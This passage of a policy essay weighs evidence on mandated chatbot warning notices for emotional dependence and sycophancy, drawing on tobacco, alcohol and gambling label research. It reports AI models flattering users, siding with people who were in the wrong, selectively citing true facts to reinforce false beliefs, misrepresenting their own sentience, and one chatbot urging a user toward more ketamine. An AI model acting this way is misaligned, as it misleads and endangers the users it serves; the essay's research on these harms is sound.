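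In a follow-up analysis of the same smokers, Brewer, Parada and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts*, found that the pictures had changed almost no beliefs and that none of their effect came through a change in perceived risk. The pictures upset people, stayed in their minds and started conversations. They also led smokers to avoid looking at the warnings, but this avoidance was associated with more attempts to quit. These findings are a problem for the step model, because they show that a warning doesn't always have to change beliefs to change behaviour. Perhaps the smokers already believed that smoking was dangerous and needed an emotional push more than information. Many chatbot users have probably never heard of sycophancy, so they have more to learn from a label, but a sentence in a banner is unlikely to provoke a strong emotional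 reaction.

Neither tobacco trial had a group with no warning. Both used a pack with a text warning as the baseline, and a chatbot banner looks much more like that text warning than like a photograph of gangrene. The trials are good evidence for adding pictures to text, but advocates of chatbot labels can't use them to show how much the text achieved.

The hazards differ too, because smoking is dangerous for every smoker, while the risk from a chatbot depends on who is using it and for what. Advice to stop therefore suits all smokers, but most chatbot users would have no reason to stop altogether. Unlike a smoker, a chatbot user can also ask the product whether a warning applies to her. If the warning is about flattery, a sycophantic chatbot may well tell her that she is too sensible to be taken in.

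### Alcohol

Alcohol is closer to chatbots in that its danger varies greatly between drinkers, but the evidence for labelling it is weaker. *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2020) found fourteen randomised trials of warnings on food and drink. Only three concerned alcohol, and most of the fourteen measured which products people selected, sometimes hypothetically, rather than what they consumed.

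Several of the same researchers then ran a trial with real purchases. Clarke, Ferrar and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of health warning labels and calorie labels on selection and purchasing*, recruited 651 people who regularly bought beer or wine online. They chose drinks for their next order in a mock-up of the Tesco website, knowing that they would have to buy them from the real one. Some saw picture warnings beside the alcoholic drinks, some saw text warnings, and some saw none. Half of each group also saw calorie labels.

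The researchers picked warnings that had discouraged imaginary purchases in earlier experiments, but found no evidence that they reduced real ones. Among people who saw no calorie labels, the average order contained 21.3 units of alcohol with picture warnings, 22.0 with text warnings and 23.7 with no warning. Among those who did see calorie labels, the ranking was reversed, with 25.7 units for picture warnings, 22.0 for text and 19.6 for no warning. Because the differences changed direction between the two groups, they look like chance.

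The trial tested a single shopping trip, and a label might do more after people have seen it at home for months. Clarke, Ferrar and colleagues cite a field study in which alcohol sales fell over fourteen months under improved labels, but the labels also carried other information, so nobody could isolate the warning's effect. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of population-level policies to reduce alcohol use* covers an older review that linked compulsory alcohol warnings to changes in people's intentions but not in their drinking. That review had serious weaknesses, though its result matches the trial's.

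Warnings are sometimes associated with changes in what people buy. In a field study of school shops in Guatemala, *Point-of-sale sugar-sweetened beverage warning posters v. control posters were associated with reductions*, students bought fewer sugary drinks where the posters carried warnings. Those students could easily buy a different drink or none, but a person who relies on a chatbot for company may have no substitute.

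### Pop-ups in gambling and on social media

The pop-up messages that gambling operators use to interrupt play are the closest parallel to the timed reminders in state chatbot laws. Both interrupt an absorbing activity that the person could otherwise continue for hours. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* covers nine studies of general pop-ups, four of them from real gambling venues, with mixed results. Several found no effect, and in one, negative messages and messages asking players to assess themselves were associated with more gambling.

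In one experiment from that review, Ginley and colleagues showed warnings to some players while they were winning and to others while they were losing. The winners played fewer rounds, and their betting sped up less than that of players who saw no pop-up, but the losers did not cut down. If chatbot users respond the same way, a reminder to take a break will work best on people who are having a good day and could easily stop without it.

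The wording and the task seem to matter. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* describes experiments in which questions such as "Do you know how long you have been playing?" affected players' thoughts and later play more than plain information did. This is hard to reconcile with the study in which self-assessment backfired. The paper also describes a more promising pop-up, which tells players that they have reached a spending limit. Players who saw it were more likely to keep to the limit. Such a message needs little persuasion because the player knows what it refers to and what to do next. A chatbot operator could copy it by letting users set their own daily limit, but it would be harder to copy for false beliefs, where a user has no running total to check.

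The evidence so far on social media labels is about what people expect to do. Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 1,012 people aged 13 to 29 rated fifteen messages shown on a mock Instagram page. They rated how much each message discouraged them from wanting to use social media and how much it raised their awareness of the harms. Every warning scored higher than the control message, but this is unsurprising because the control was about seat belts.

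The comparison with a message suggesting a screen break is more useful. According to HealthDay's *Social Media Warnings Could Discourage Use Among Teens, Young Adults* (2026), participants rated the health warnings 0.16 to 0.30 higher than the break message, except for a warning about addiction, which they rated only 0.07 higher. Both results are unfavourable for chatbot notices, because several chatbot laws rely on break reminders and addiction is the social media hazard that most resembles emotional dependence.

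These ratings are also poor evidence of how people will behave. Noar and colleagues leave such ratings out of their account of how warnings work, because they know of no evidence that people must judge a warning effective for it to have an effect. The Stanford team acknowledges that it has yet to test whether warnings reduce actual use. Anna Grummon, who led the study, points out that a warning on a cigarette pack stays there, whereas the social media laws now in effect require pop-ups, which researchers know much less about.

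In the experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warnings on misleading AI-made images reduced people's belief in the images and their stated willingness to share them. Labels stating only that AI had made an image did not necessarily change how people engaged with it. Most of the state chatbot laws require this limited kind of disclosure. The experiments tested labels on other people's posts, not on conversations, but they give some reason to doubt that telling users "this is AI" will change much by itself.

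### Habituation and the cost of warning everyone

Noar and colleagues estimate that someone who smokes a pack a day may see the pack 7,300 times a year. That is far more exposure than any advertising campaign could buy, but seeing a warning so often can also make the smoker notice it less, an effect called habituation. A permanent chatbot banner would quickly have the same problem, because heavy users, who may most need the warning, would see it most often.

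Canada has tried to counter habituation by rotating sixteen pictorial warnings and later replacing them. In 2024 it also became the first country to require warnings on individual cigarettes. Even so, *Evaluating early implementation of the innovative Canadian policy of cigarette stick warnings* treats it as established that warnings lose their effect with repetition, whatever their size or content.

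Rotating warnings can solve only part of the problem. A study of 12,600 people in ten European countries, summarised by NAQC, a North American association of quit-smoking helplines, distinguishes getting used to a particular picture from getting used to pictorial warnings in general. A new picture helps only with the first. Operators in New York could reword their companion notice every month, but platforms can't vary California's social media label, even if users stop reading it.

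A warning can keep its effect even as people pay less attention to it. Over the four weeks of the 2016 cigarette trial, the smokers' emotional reaction to the pictures weakened, while smokers in both groups reported growing intentions to quit and skipped more cigarettes. But the trial was short, and a chatbot banner might stay on screen for years.

Warning everyone about a rare harm has a further cost, because most of the people who respond were never in danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a million users and that one in a thousand is at risk of serious harm. If 2.5% of all users respond to a banner by using the chatbot less, 25 of them were at risk and nearly 25,000 were not. With cigarettes this problem hardly arises, since everyone who cuts down is likely to benefit. With a chatbot, the banner does more good than harm only if

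q × B > (1 − q) × C

where q is the share of users at risk, B is the benefit to an at-risk user who responds, and C is the cost to any other user who responds. In the example, B must be more than 999 times as large as C. The response rate has dropped out of the formula. A banner that persuades twice as many people does twice as much good and also twice as much harm, so making it more persuasive can't rescue a badly aimed warning.

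For suicide, the condition may be easy to meet if the other users lose only a few evenings of chat. It is harder to meet for milder harms, or if some of the 25,000 were getting real help. The balance also shifts if the two groups respond at different rates. A triggered notice aims to reach mostly people at risk, but an untargeted banner could mostly influence people who are not, since a man whose chatbot has spent a week confirming his delusion may be especially unlikely to think the banner applies to him.

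California's Proposition 65 shows that broad warning duties can produce uninformative warnings. It requires businesses to warn people about exposure to listed chemicals above a set level. The Cato Institute's *Too Much (Questionable) Information* reports that restaurants have had to warn customers about olives, bread and chicken because these contain traces of substances that cause cancer in rodents. Probably the most common notice states that an area contains "a chemical known to the State of California to cause cancer", without naming it. A diner who sees the same notice everywhere cannot tell a serious risk from a trivial one. The attorneys general's permanent warning about "potentially harmful outputs" could become just as uninformative if every chatbot carried it.

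### Effects on people other than the user

Defenders of labels can accept most of this and reply that labels also influence people who never use the product, such as parents. Tech Policy Press' *State-Mandated Social Media Warning Labels Open New Front in Battle* recounts a survey, cited by the then Surgeon General, in which 76% of respondents said they would limit or monitor their children's social media use after an official warning. Respondents were only stating an intention, though, and the alcohol trial is a reason to discount it. Parents may also never see a notice inside a teenager's private chat. They are more likely to see one in the app store, before anyone downloads the app.

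Labels might also change what people regard as normal. In the 2016 cigarette trial, smokers with picture warnings talked more about the warnings and about quitting, and in the follow-up analysis these conversations accounted for part of the effect. But friends can see a cigarette pack and comment on it, while most people talk to a chatbot alone. News coverage of a new law might start more conversations than the banner itself.

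The best support for the defenders comes from Proposition 65, the California law that requires cancer warnings. It can lead companies to change their products even if no shopper reads the label. In interviews reported in Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law*, companies consistently said they would rather remove a listed chemical than post a warning about it. The effect can spread beyond the state. *Informing Californians' Choices and Reducing Chemical Exposures*, from OEHHA, the agency that administers the law, cites a study in which more than half of the interviewed manufacturers that had reformulated products for California also sold the new versions elsewhere.

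Critics dispute how much good Prop 65 has done. Cato Institute's *De-Sludging California's Prop 65* objects that after more than 33 years there was no empirical evidence of better public health. Silent Spring's researchers have since found that levels of some chemicals in people's bodies fell, both in California and nationwide. That finding measures exposure rather than health, and other rules or market changes could also have contributed. Environmental Health News' *California law is pushing companies to ditch toxic chemicals* adds that the law doesn't stop companies from substituting equally harmful chemicals. A chatbot company could similarly train away open flattery but leave subtler agreement in place.

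A manufacturer can avoid the Proposition 65 warning by changing its product, which gives it a reason to do so. A label that every chatbot must carry gives companies no such incentive, because one that made its model less sycophantic would have to display the same banner as one that did nothing. Lawmakers could create this incentive by exempting chatbots that pass a test for sycophancy, though they would first need a test that companies couldn't easily game. California's SB 243 already has a weak version of it for a different trait, since an operator could avoid having to tell adults that they are talking to an AI by making the chatbot less human-like. But plainly advertising the app as AI would probably also let the operator avoid the disclosure, and would cost much less.

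## Notices about emotional dependence

Most people who use a chatbot every day are not emotionally dependent on it. People can use a chatbot heavily, feel attached to it or take comfort in it and still be able to cut back and maintain their other relationships and daily life. A warning about dependence therefore has to describe the problem clearly enough for the few who have it to recognise themselves, without alarming everyone else.

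### Telling dependence from attachment

A programmer who consults a chatbot about code for six hours a day and never thinks about it at weekends is a frequent user but isn't dependent on it. A widower who chats with an AI companion for half an hour every evening may be attached to it and find it comforting, but he isn't dependent either if he still has lunch with his friends and could skip a week without much trouble.

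A real case is harder to classify. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion chatbot over more than a year, during a lonely and stressful time. After an update made the chatbot less warm, the user felt rejected, grieved for it and then stopped using it. The grief suggests dependence, but the user was able to stop, and may have been lonely before starting to use the chatbot.

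Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, judge reliance on AI for emotional support by its quality instead of its amount. They call it overreliance when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it erodes the user's autonomy. They examined 114 Character.AI and Replika conversations donated by 110 adults. At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm appeared in only 10.5%. An operator that sent a warning after a single sign would mostly warn people whose conversations show no harm.

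Researchers usually measure dependence with questionnaires, but these differ in what they count, so two studies of "dependence" may be describing different groups of people. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale includes questions about preoccupation with the chatbot, lost sleep and hiding one's use from others. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, left out its questions about failed attempts to cut down and anxiety when the chatbot is unavailable, because another part of their survey covered similar topics. A failed attempt to cut down is probably the clearest sign that a habit is hard to reduce. The scale in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) includes the statement "I regard this AI as my emotional companion", which a widower who uses a chatbot for company could happily agree with. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found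 that young adults' own judgments of whether they were dependent did not match current measures.

### How many users are affected

The best-known estimate comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company looked for signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". The share who are dependent could be lower, because heightened attachment is a weaker condition than dependence and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. It could also be higher, because users may stop seeing friends without mentioning it in their chats.

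Seeking comfort from AI is far more common than depending on it emotionally. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. If OpenAI's figure is roughly right, most of these people are not dependent.

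An untargeted banner on a general-purpose chatbot is hard to justify because so few users are at risk. With 0.15% of users at risk and equal response rates in both groups, the banner does more good than harm only if the benefit to each at-risk user who responds is more than about 666 times the harm to each other user who responds. The required ratio is probably lower on a companion app, which attracts people looking for a relationship.

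### Whether chatbots cause dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. After the first week, participants averaged only 1.45 on a dependence scale from 1 to 5.

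Participants who chatted for longer ended the trial more dependent and lonelier, and socialised less, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so this is only a correlation. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have chatted more.

The randomised comparisons could show what affects dependence, but accounts of their results conflict. Fang and colleagues report that both voice groups were less dependent than the text group, and that people given personal topics were less dependent than those who chose their own. These comparisons adjust for time spent chatting, which the assigned version affected. Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can create a difference where there was none. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial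 Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), another abstract of the same trial, reports no significant effects from the experimental conditions. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot establish whether using ChatGPT made anyone more dependent.

Kirk and colleagues provide stronger evidence of cause. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experience. The 2,028 participants talked to a randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with relationship-avoiding versions, relationship-seeking ones raised sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by about as much.

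Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants fitted a pattern of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more developed the pattern. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the chatbot's behaviour probably caused the increase. But the pattern is based on trends in ratings, and someone could fit it without neglecting their friends. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health.

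Other randomised studies measured loneliness more than dependence. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people either chatted with Replika or played word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports no overall effect on loneliness or social health among the 183 participants, and says a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the companion. A trial that small could easily miss a modest effect. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults found that chatbot conversations may leave people lonelier.

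Longer studies can't settle whether chatbot use causes dependence, because they don't assign participants to use a chatbot for a year. Suh and colleagues contacted 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment that had found no rise in dependence. Those who had been more strongly motivated to use AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, later reported more problematic use. What they used AI for, especially managing their feelings, explained more of this link than how often they used it. However, the researchers measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may have had the problem all along. The questionnaire also counts turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom, so part of the link with emotional use is built into the measure.

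Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively or more personally spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak, with standardised coefficients of up to −0.17 and 0.15. Multiplied together, they imply that someone one standard deviation above average in chatbot engagement would score about a fortieth of a standard deviation lower in well-being by this route. The researchers measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so some people may have turned to the chatbot because they were seeing friends less. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a year-long study in four English-speaking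 countries in which the influence seemed to run both ways.

In Zhang and colleagues' second survey, a quarter of respondents (108 of 439) had stopped using Character.AI. Many users, then, can give up even a companion chatbot.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the first premise of the argument for a mandate. A relationship-seeking chatbot can cause attachment within a month, and some users report real trouble, but the trials do not show that ordinary chatbot use causes dependence. The premise also holds only if users underestimate the hazard, and the evidence for that is indirect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A new user would have had trouble predicting that the chatbot's appeal would fade while their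 sadness at parting from it grew.

Some heavy users already recognise the problem. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes posts in which teenagers complained that overusing Character.AI had disrupted their sleep, schoolwork and relationships. These users may need help to stop more than a warning.

### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

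Laws that require chatbots to remind people they are talking to a machine rest on the assumption that people become attached because they forget what the chatbot is. If so, a reminder should weaken the attachment.

The evidence counts against the simplest version of this, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it isn't human. The Reddit user who grieved for a companion knew this all along, and *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that people gave emotional weight to their conversations with AI despite knowing it was artificial. These accounts come from people who chose to post about their experience, so they can't be used to estimate how many users are confused.

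Assemblymember Alex Bores's version of the argument is harder to refute. In it, a reminder interrupts people who know a chatbot is not a person but have stopped acting on that knowledge. People can cry at a film they know is fiction, and a notice on the screen would probably interrupt the feeling. But a similar notice in a chatbot might not reduce the user's attachment to it.

Users can also know that a chatbot isn't human and still be wrong about what it is. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with relationship-seeking AI increased people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points out of 100, and shifted their view of the chatbot from a tool toward a friend by about 14 points. Most participants still didn't think AI was conscious. But a notice that a chatbot isn't human doesn't correct a user who has begun to believe that her companion misses her. She would get more use from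 the phrase "unable to feel human emotion", which New York's enacted law leaves out.

### The argument that reminders do harm

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in Trends in Cognitive Sciences that the reminders could make things worse. The Independent gives their paper's title as "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky". It is an opinion paper and reports no new experiment.

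One concern is that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could deepen their attachment to it. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them. Confiding in someone, human or not, tends to increase closeness. Research supports both points, but the claim that a reminder would make people confide more is conjecture.

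They also argue that reminding an isolated user that her only confidant is a machine could make her feel more alone. Recent research has documented a "bittersweet paradox" in which users feel supported by a chatbot but sad that it isn't a person. Reminders probably provoke that sadness sometimes, but it is unknown how often, how badly or for how long.

Their gravest concern is suicide. Campos-Castillo suggests that telling users their companion can't be reached in this reality could lead some to try to join the companion, and points out that a young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. She adds, in an interview for Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), that two teenagers who died had written about "shifting" to another reality, but acknowledges that outside stress and mental health struggles may explain both that interest and their chatbot use. This is a reason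 to be careful about what a notice tells someone in crisis, but it is not evidence that existing notices have caused any deaths.

The case against reminders is also somewhat inconsistent. If a reminder has no effect because users already know what it tells them, it should not change how much they confide or how lonely they feel. It can do harm only by bringing a known fact to mind, and Bores expected it to help in the same way. The two researchers could answer that bringing the fact to mind makes people sad without making them less attached. That is plausible, but only an experiment could establish it.

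No published experiment seems to have tested how the timing or wording of a "not human" reminder affects dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest with a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, but they tested it in conversations about a personal conflict, not in long relationships. A proper trial would have to be large. If 23% of users would develop the pattern that Kirk and colleagues identified, and a reminder cut this to 21%, researchers would need about 6,700 people in each group, with and without the reminder, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual standard of statistical significance. Recruiting that many people would be hard for a university but probably easy for a large chatbot operator.

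Supporters can reply that the harms are as unproven as the benefits, and that legislators can't wait for complete evidence. JCOTS, the Virginia commission, finds little evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but concludes that the observable risks justify legislation anyway, partly because policy on social media lagged so far behind the harm. This argument supports legislating on chatbots in general, but it doesn't support choosing this particular notice. JCOTS recommends targeting design features and reviewing a law's effects once it is in force.

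A better reply is that some chatbots mislead people about themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations tended to go on for longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its sentience. This is a correlation, but a notice that contradicts a companion chatbot's claim to have feelings is of some use to the user. The operator could also stop the chatbot from making the claim.

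Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think that reminders may be useful in some contexts and less risky outside emotionally intense conversations, and UW-Milwaukee quotes Laestadius's call to identify when operators should pause them. This seems the most useful part of their argument, because a reminder that runs on a timer can appear just as someone is describing suicidal thoughts. State companion laws already require operators to detect such conversations, so operators could hold the reminder back and show only the crisis referral. A strict rule about intervals could forbid that pause, but lawmakers could add a one-line exception.

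### Break reminders

A reminder to take a break avoids the problem of telling lonely people that their confidant is a machine. ChatGPT already has one, which asks users whether it is a good time for a break. Users must dismiss it to continue, according to Windows Report's *ChatGPT Will Now Ask You to Take Breaks in Long Conversations*.

There appears to be no published trial of break reminders in chatbots, so the mixed results from gambling pop-ups are still the closest guide. OpenAI reported that an update had cut undesirable replies in conversations about emotional reliance by about 80%, and mentioned the break reminders in the same post. But that figure measures the model's replies, so it is not evidence that the reminders worked.

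Break reminders appear after a long session, but session length may be a poor sign of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* suggests that how often people turn to a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, may be more informative. Someone who opens a companion app forty times a day for three minutes each time spends two hours on it without ever having a long session. In Fang and colleagues' trial, longer use was associated with higher dependence, yet the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so a three-hour timer would probably never have gone off for any participant.

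A break reminder would often appear to people who don't need it, such as a programmer spending a long afternoon debugging. She can dismiss it with a click, so the reminder is nearly harmless. But a dependent user who sees it learns nothing about the risk, and "take a break" is not very helpful advice for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

### A draft dependence notice

An explicit warning could name the hazard, which neither of the other notices does. Here is one possible text:

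> Some people come to depend on chatbots for support and find it hard to cut back. People who use chatbots more tend to spend less time with others. If you are struggling to cut back, you can set a daily limit here and contact a friend or a support line.

| Words | What they claim or ask | Support |
|---|---|---|
| "Some people" | It happens, but not to most users | Good, although nobody has a reliable count |
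| "come to depend on chatbots for support" | Dependence develops with use | Partial: attachment grew within four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who did not establish lasting dependence |
| "find it hard to cut back" | Some users lose control of their use | Users' own accounts |
| "tend to spend less time with others" | More use goes with less contact | Correlations in Fang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues |
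| "set a daily limit here" | The user should open a setting and choose a number | Untested in chatbots; spending limits showed promise in gambling |
| "contact a friend or a support line" | The user should talk to a person | One experiment with students |

The word "depend" was chosen over "addicted", which would overstate the evidence and could add to the shame some users already feel. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) found that people who relied on AI companions described stigma and judged themselves for it. Users who feel accused may hide the habit instead of asking for help.

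The notice's second sentence is the weakest. "Tend to" is accurate, but many readers will take it to mean that chatbots isolate people, which the studies don't establish. "Can isolate you" would be more vivid but would make that unsupported claim outright. A cautious regulator could delete the sentence with little loss, because the hazard is in the first sentence and the advice is in the third.

The condition "if you are struggling to cut back" directs the advice to the people who need it. The widower can decide that it doesn't apply to him and ignore it. But a dependent user can do the same, because the notice leaves the judgment to her. The people most absorbed in a chatbot may be the least likely to think they are struggling.

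The advice to contact a person has some experimental support. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes a two-week study in which students texted a randomly chosen peer or a highly supportive chatbot every day, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Those who texted a peer became less lonely. Those who texted the chatbot ended up no less lonely than the journal writers, although chatting temporarily improved their mood. Because the researchers supplied the peer and a lonely user would have to find one, the draft also offers a support line, which would have to accept people who are lonely but not in crisis.

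The draft also says "cut back" rather than "stop". The Reddit user's grief came after a sudden change in the companion, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concern about isolated users also applies to an abrupt break. A daily limit lets someone reduce their use gradually while they find other company.

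## Notices about reinforcement of false beliefs

A chatbot can strengthen a false belief even in a user who has no attachment to the chatbot. For example, a man might ask whether he was right to shout at his sister, read that his anger was understandable, and become more certain that he was right, all within ten minutes. A notice about dependence would not apply to him.

### Factual errors, agreement and delusions

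A notice about false beliefs might have to address any of three problems. A chatbot can state a factual error, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. It can side with a user who is in the wrong. It can also strengthen a delusion, a false belief held so firmly that contrary evidence does not change it.

An accuracy notice, like the one in New York's vetoed bill, covers only factual errors. The reply the man read may not have contained any false statements for him to check. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the answer "You did what's right for you", which flatters her even though it disagrees with what she wrote.

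Delusions seem better suited to an accuracy notice, because the belief is at least false. But a chatbot can lead someone to a false belief using only true statements. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a simulation in which vaccines are safe but the simulated user is unsure whether they are. In each round she says which way she leans, and the chatbot mentions one of two news headlines. Each headline has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the false belief.

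An impartial chatbot picks a headline at random, so 40% of its replies favour the false belief. A sycophantic chatbot that never lies picks whichever true headline agrees better with what the user has just said. When she leans toward the false belief, it can support her unless both headlines contradict her, and the chance of finding a supportive one is

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

The user takes these headlines for a fair sample of the news. She grows more doubtful about vaccines, voices the doubt more often and gets more headlines that support it. Each headline multiplies her odds on the belief it supports by 1.5 (0.6/0.4). If she starts at even odds and sees twelve more headlines for the false belief than for the true one, she becomes 99% certain that vaccines are dangerous. If she had leaned the other way in the first few rounds, she would probably have ended up sure of the truth.

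Experiments with real people suggest that selective facts matter outside simulations too. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain mainly by presenting facts one-sidedly. Participants also tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who followed an accuracy notice and checked each fact would find it correct, and might trust the chatbot more as a result.

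Even for plain factual errors, there is little evidence that accuracy notices work. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant effect of a disclaimer's placement among 52 participants. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson about AI did not reduce people's overreliance on incorrect recommendations from ChatGPT. A lesson demands more of people than a one-line notice under a text box, so this result is not encouraging for such notices.

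### What agreement does to people's judgement

The best evidence that sycophancy harms ordinary users comes from a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*. They tested eleven leading models on requests for advice and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

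The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat, with either a model that took their side or one that did not. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" and about half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

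In another of the three experiments, Cheng and colleagues effectively tested an AI disclosure. They showed participants the same replies but told some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the replies less when they thought an AI had written them, yet the replies influenced them just as much.

The one-point difference probably overstates the harm, because the experiment had no neutral chatbot. The comparison chatbot gave critical replies about what the participant had done, so part of the difference may come from people who became less sure of themselves after reading them. The researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral comparison hard to build.

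*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who used a chatbot with people who didn't, and got a more reassuring result. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and then most discussed the decision with an AI before choosing. The AI gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to move people further apart.

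A version made more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not drive them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery, discount it, and learn from the remaining information. If they are right, a banner about agreement would tell regular users something they already allow for. The first premise of the argument for a mandate is that users underestimate the hazard, and this would be false for regular users. It might still be true for newcomers. Choices converged less among participants who used AI less than once a week, which fits the idea that they had not yet learned to discount its flattery.

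The two results are compatible because sycophantic chatbots are unusually bad at advising on quarrels. A chatbot can give an investor new information about shares even while it flatters her, but its only information about the man's sister is what he has typed. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which is the information he most needs. So the case for a warning is stronger for personal advice than for everyday decisions in general.

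### How common chatbot-fed delusions are

Journalists and some researchers use the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which someone becomes dangerously sure of an outlandish belief over long conversations with a chatbot. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

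Nobody has a reliable count of such cases. The Human Line Project, which collects reports of them, had documented almost 300 when Chandra and colleagues wrote, and reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. These figures can't be turned into a rate, since most people affected presumably never report it, and some of those who do might have become ill without a chatbot. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs. Because the analysis covered conversations that had gone wrong, it can't show how often that happens.

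In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 560,000 people. The figure includes people who were already ill, so it roughly measures how many vulnerable people a notice would have to reach, not how many the chatbot harmed.

Targeting a warning at these people would be hard. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports that a disproportionate share of known cases are first episodes of psychosis. A notice for "users with a history of psychosis" would therefore miss many of those at risk, including Torres.

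### The experiment with three banners

The only direct test of a warning about sycophancy in personal advice is the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the Science study. They recruited 2,800 adults online and analysed the answers of 2,610. Each participant recalled a real dispute similar to one of four examples, such as leaving someone out or meddling in someone else's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

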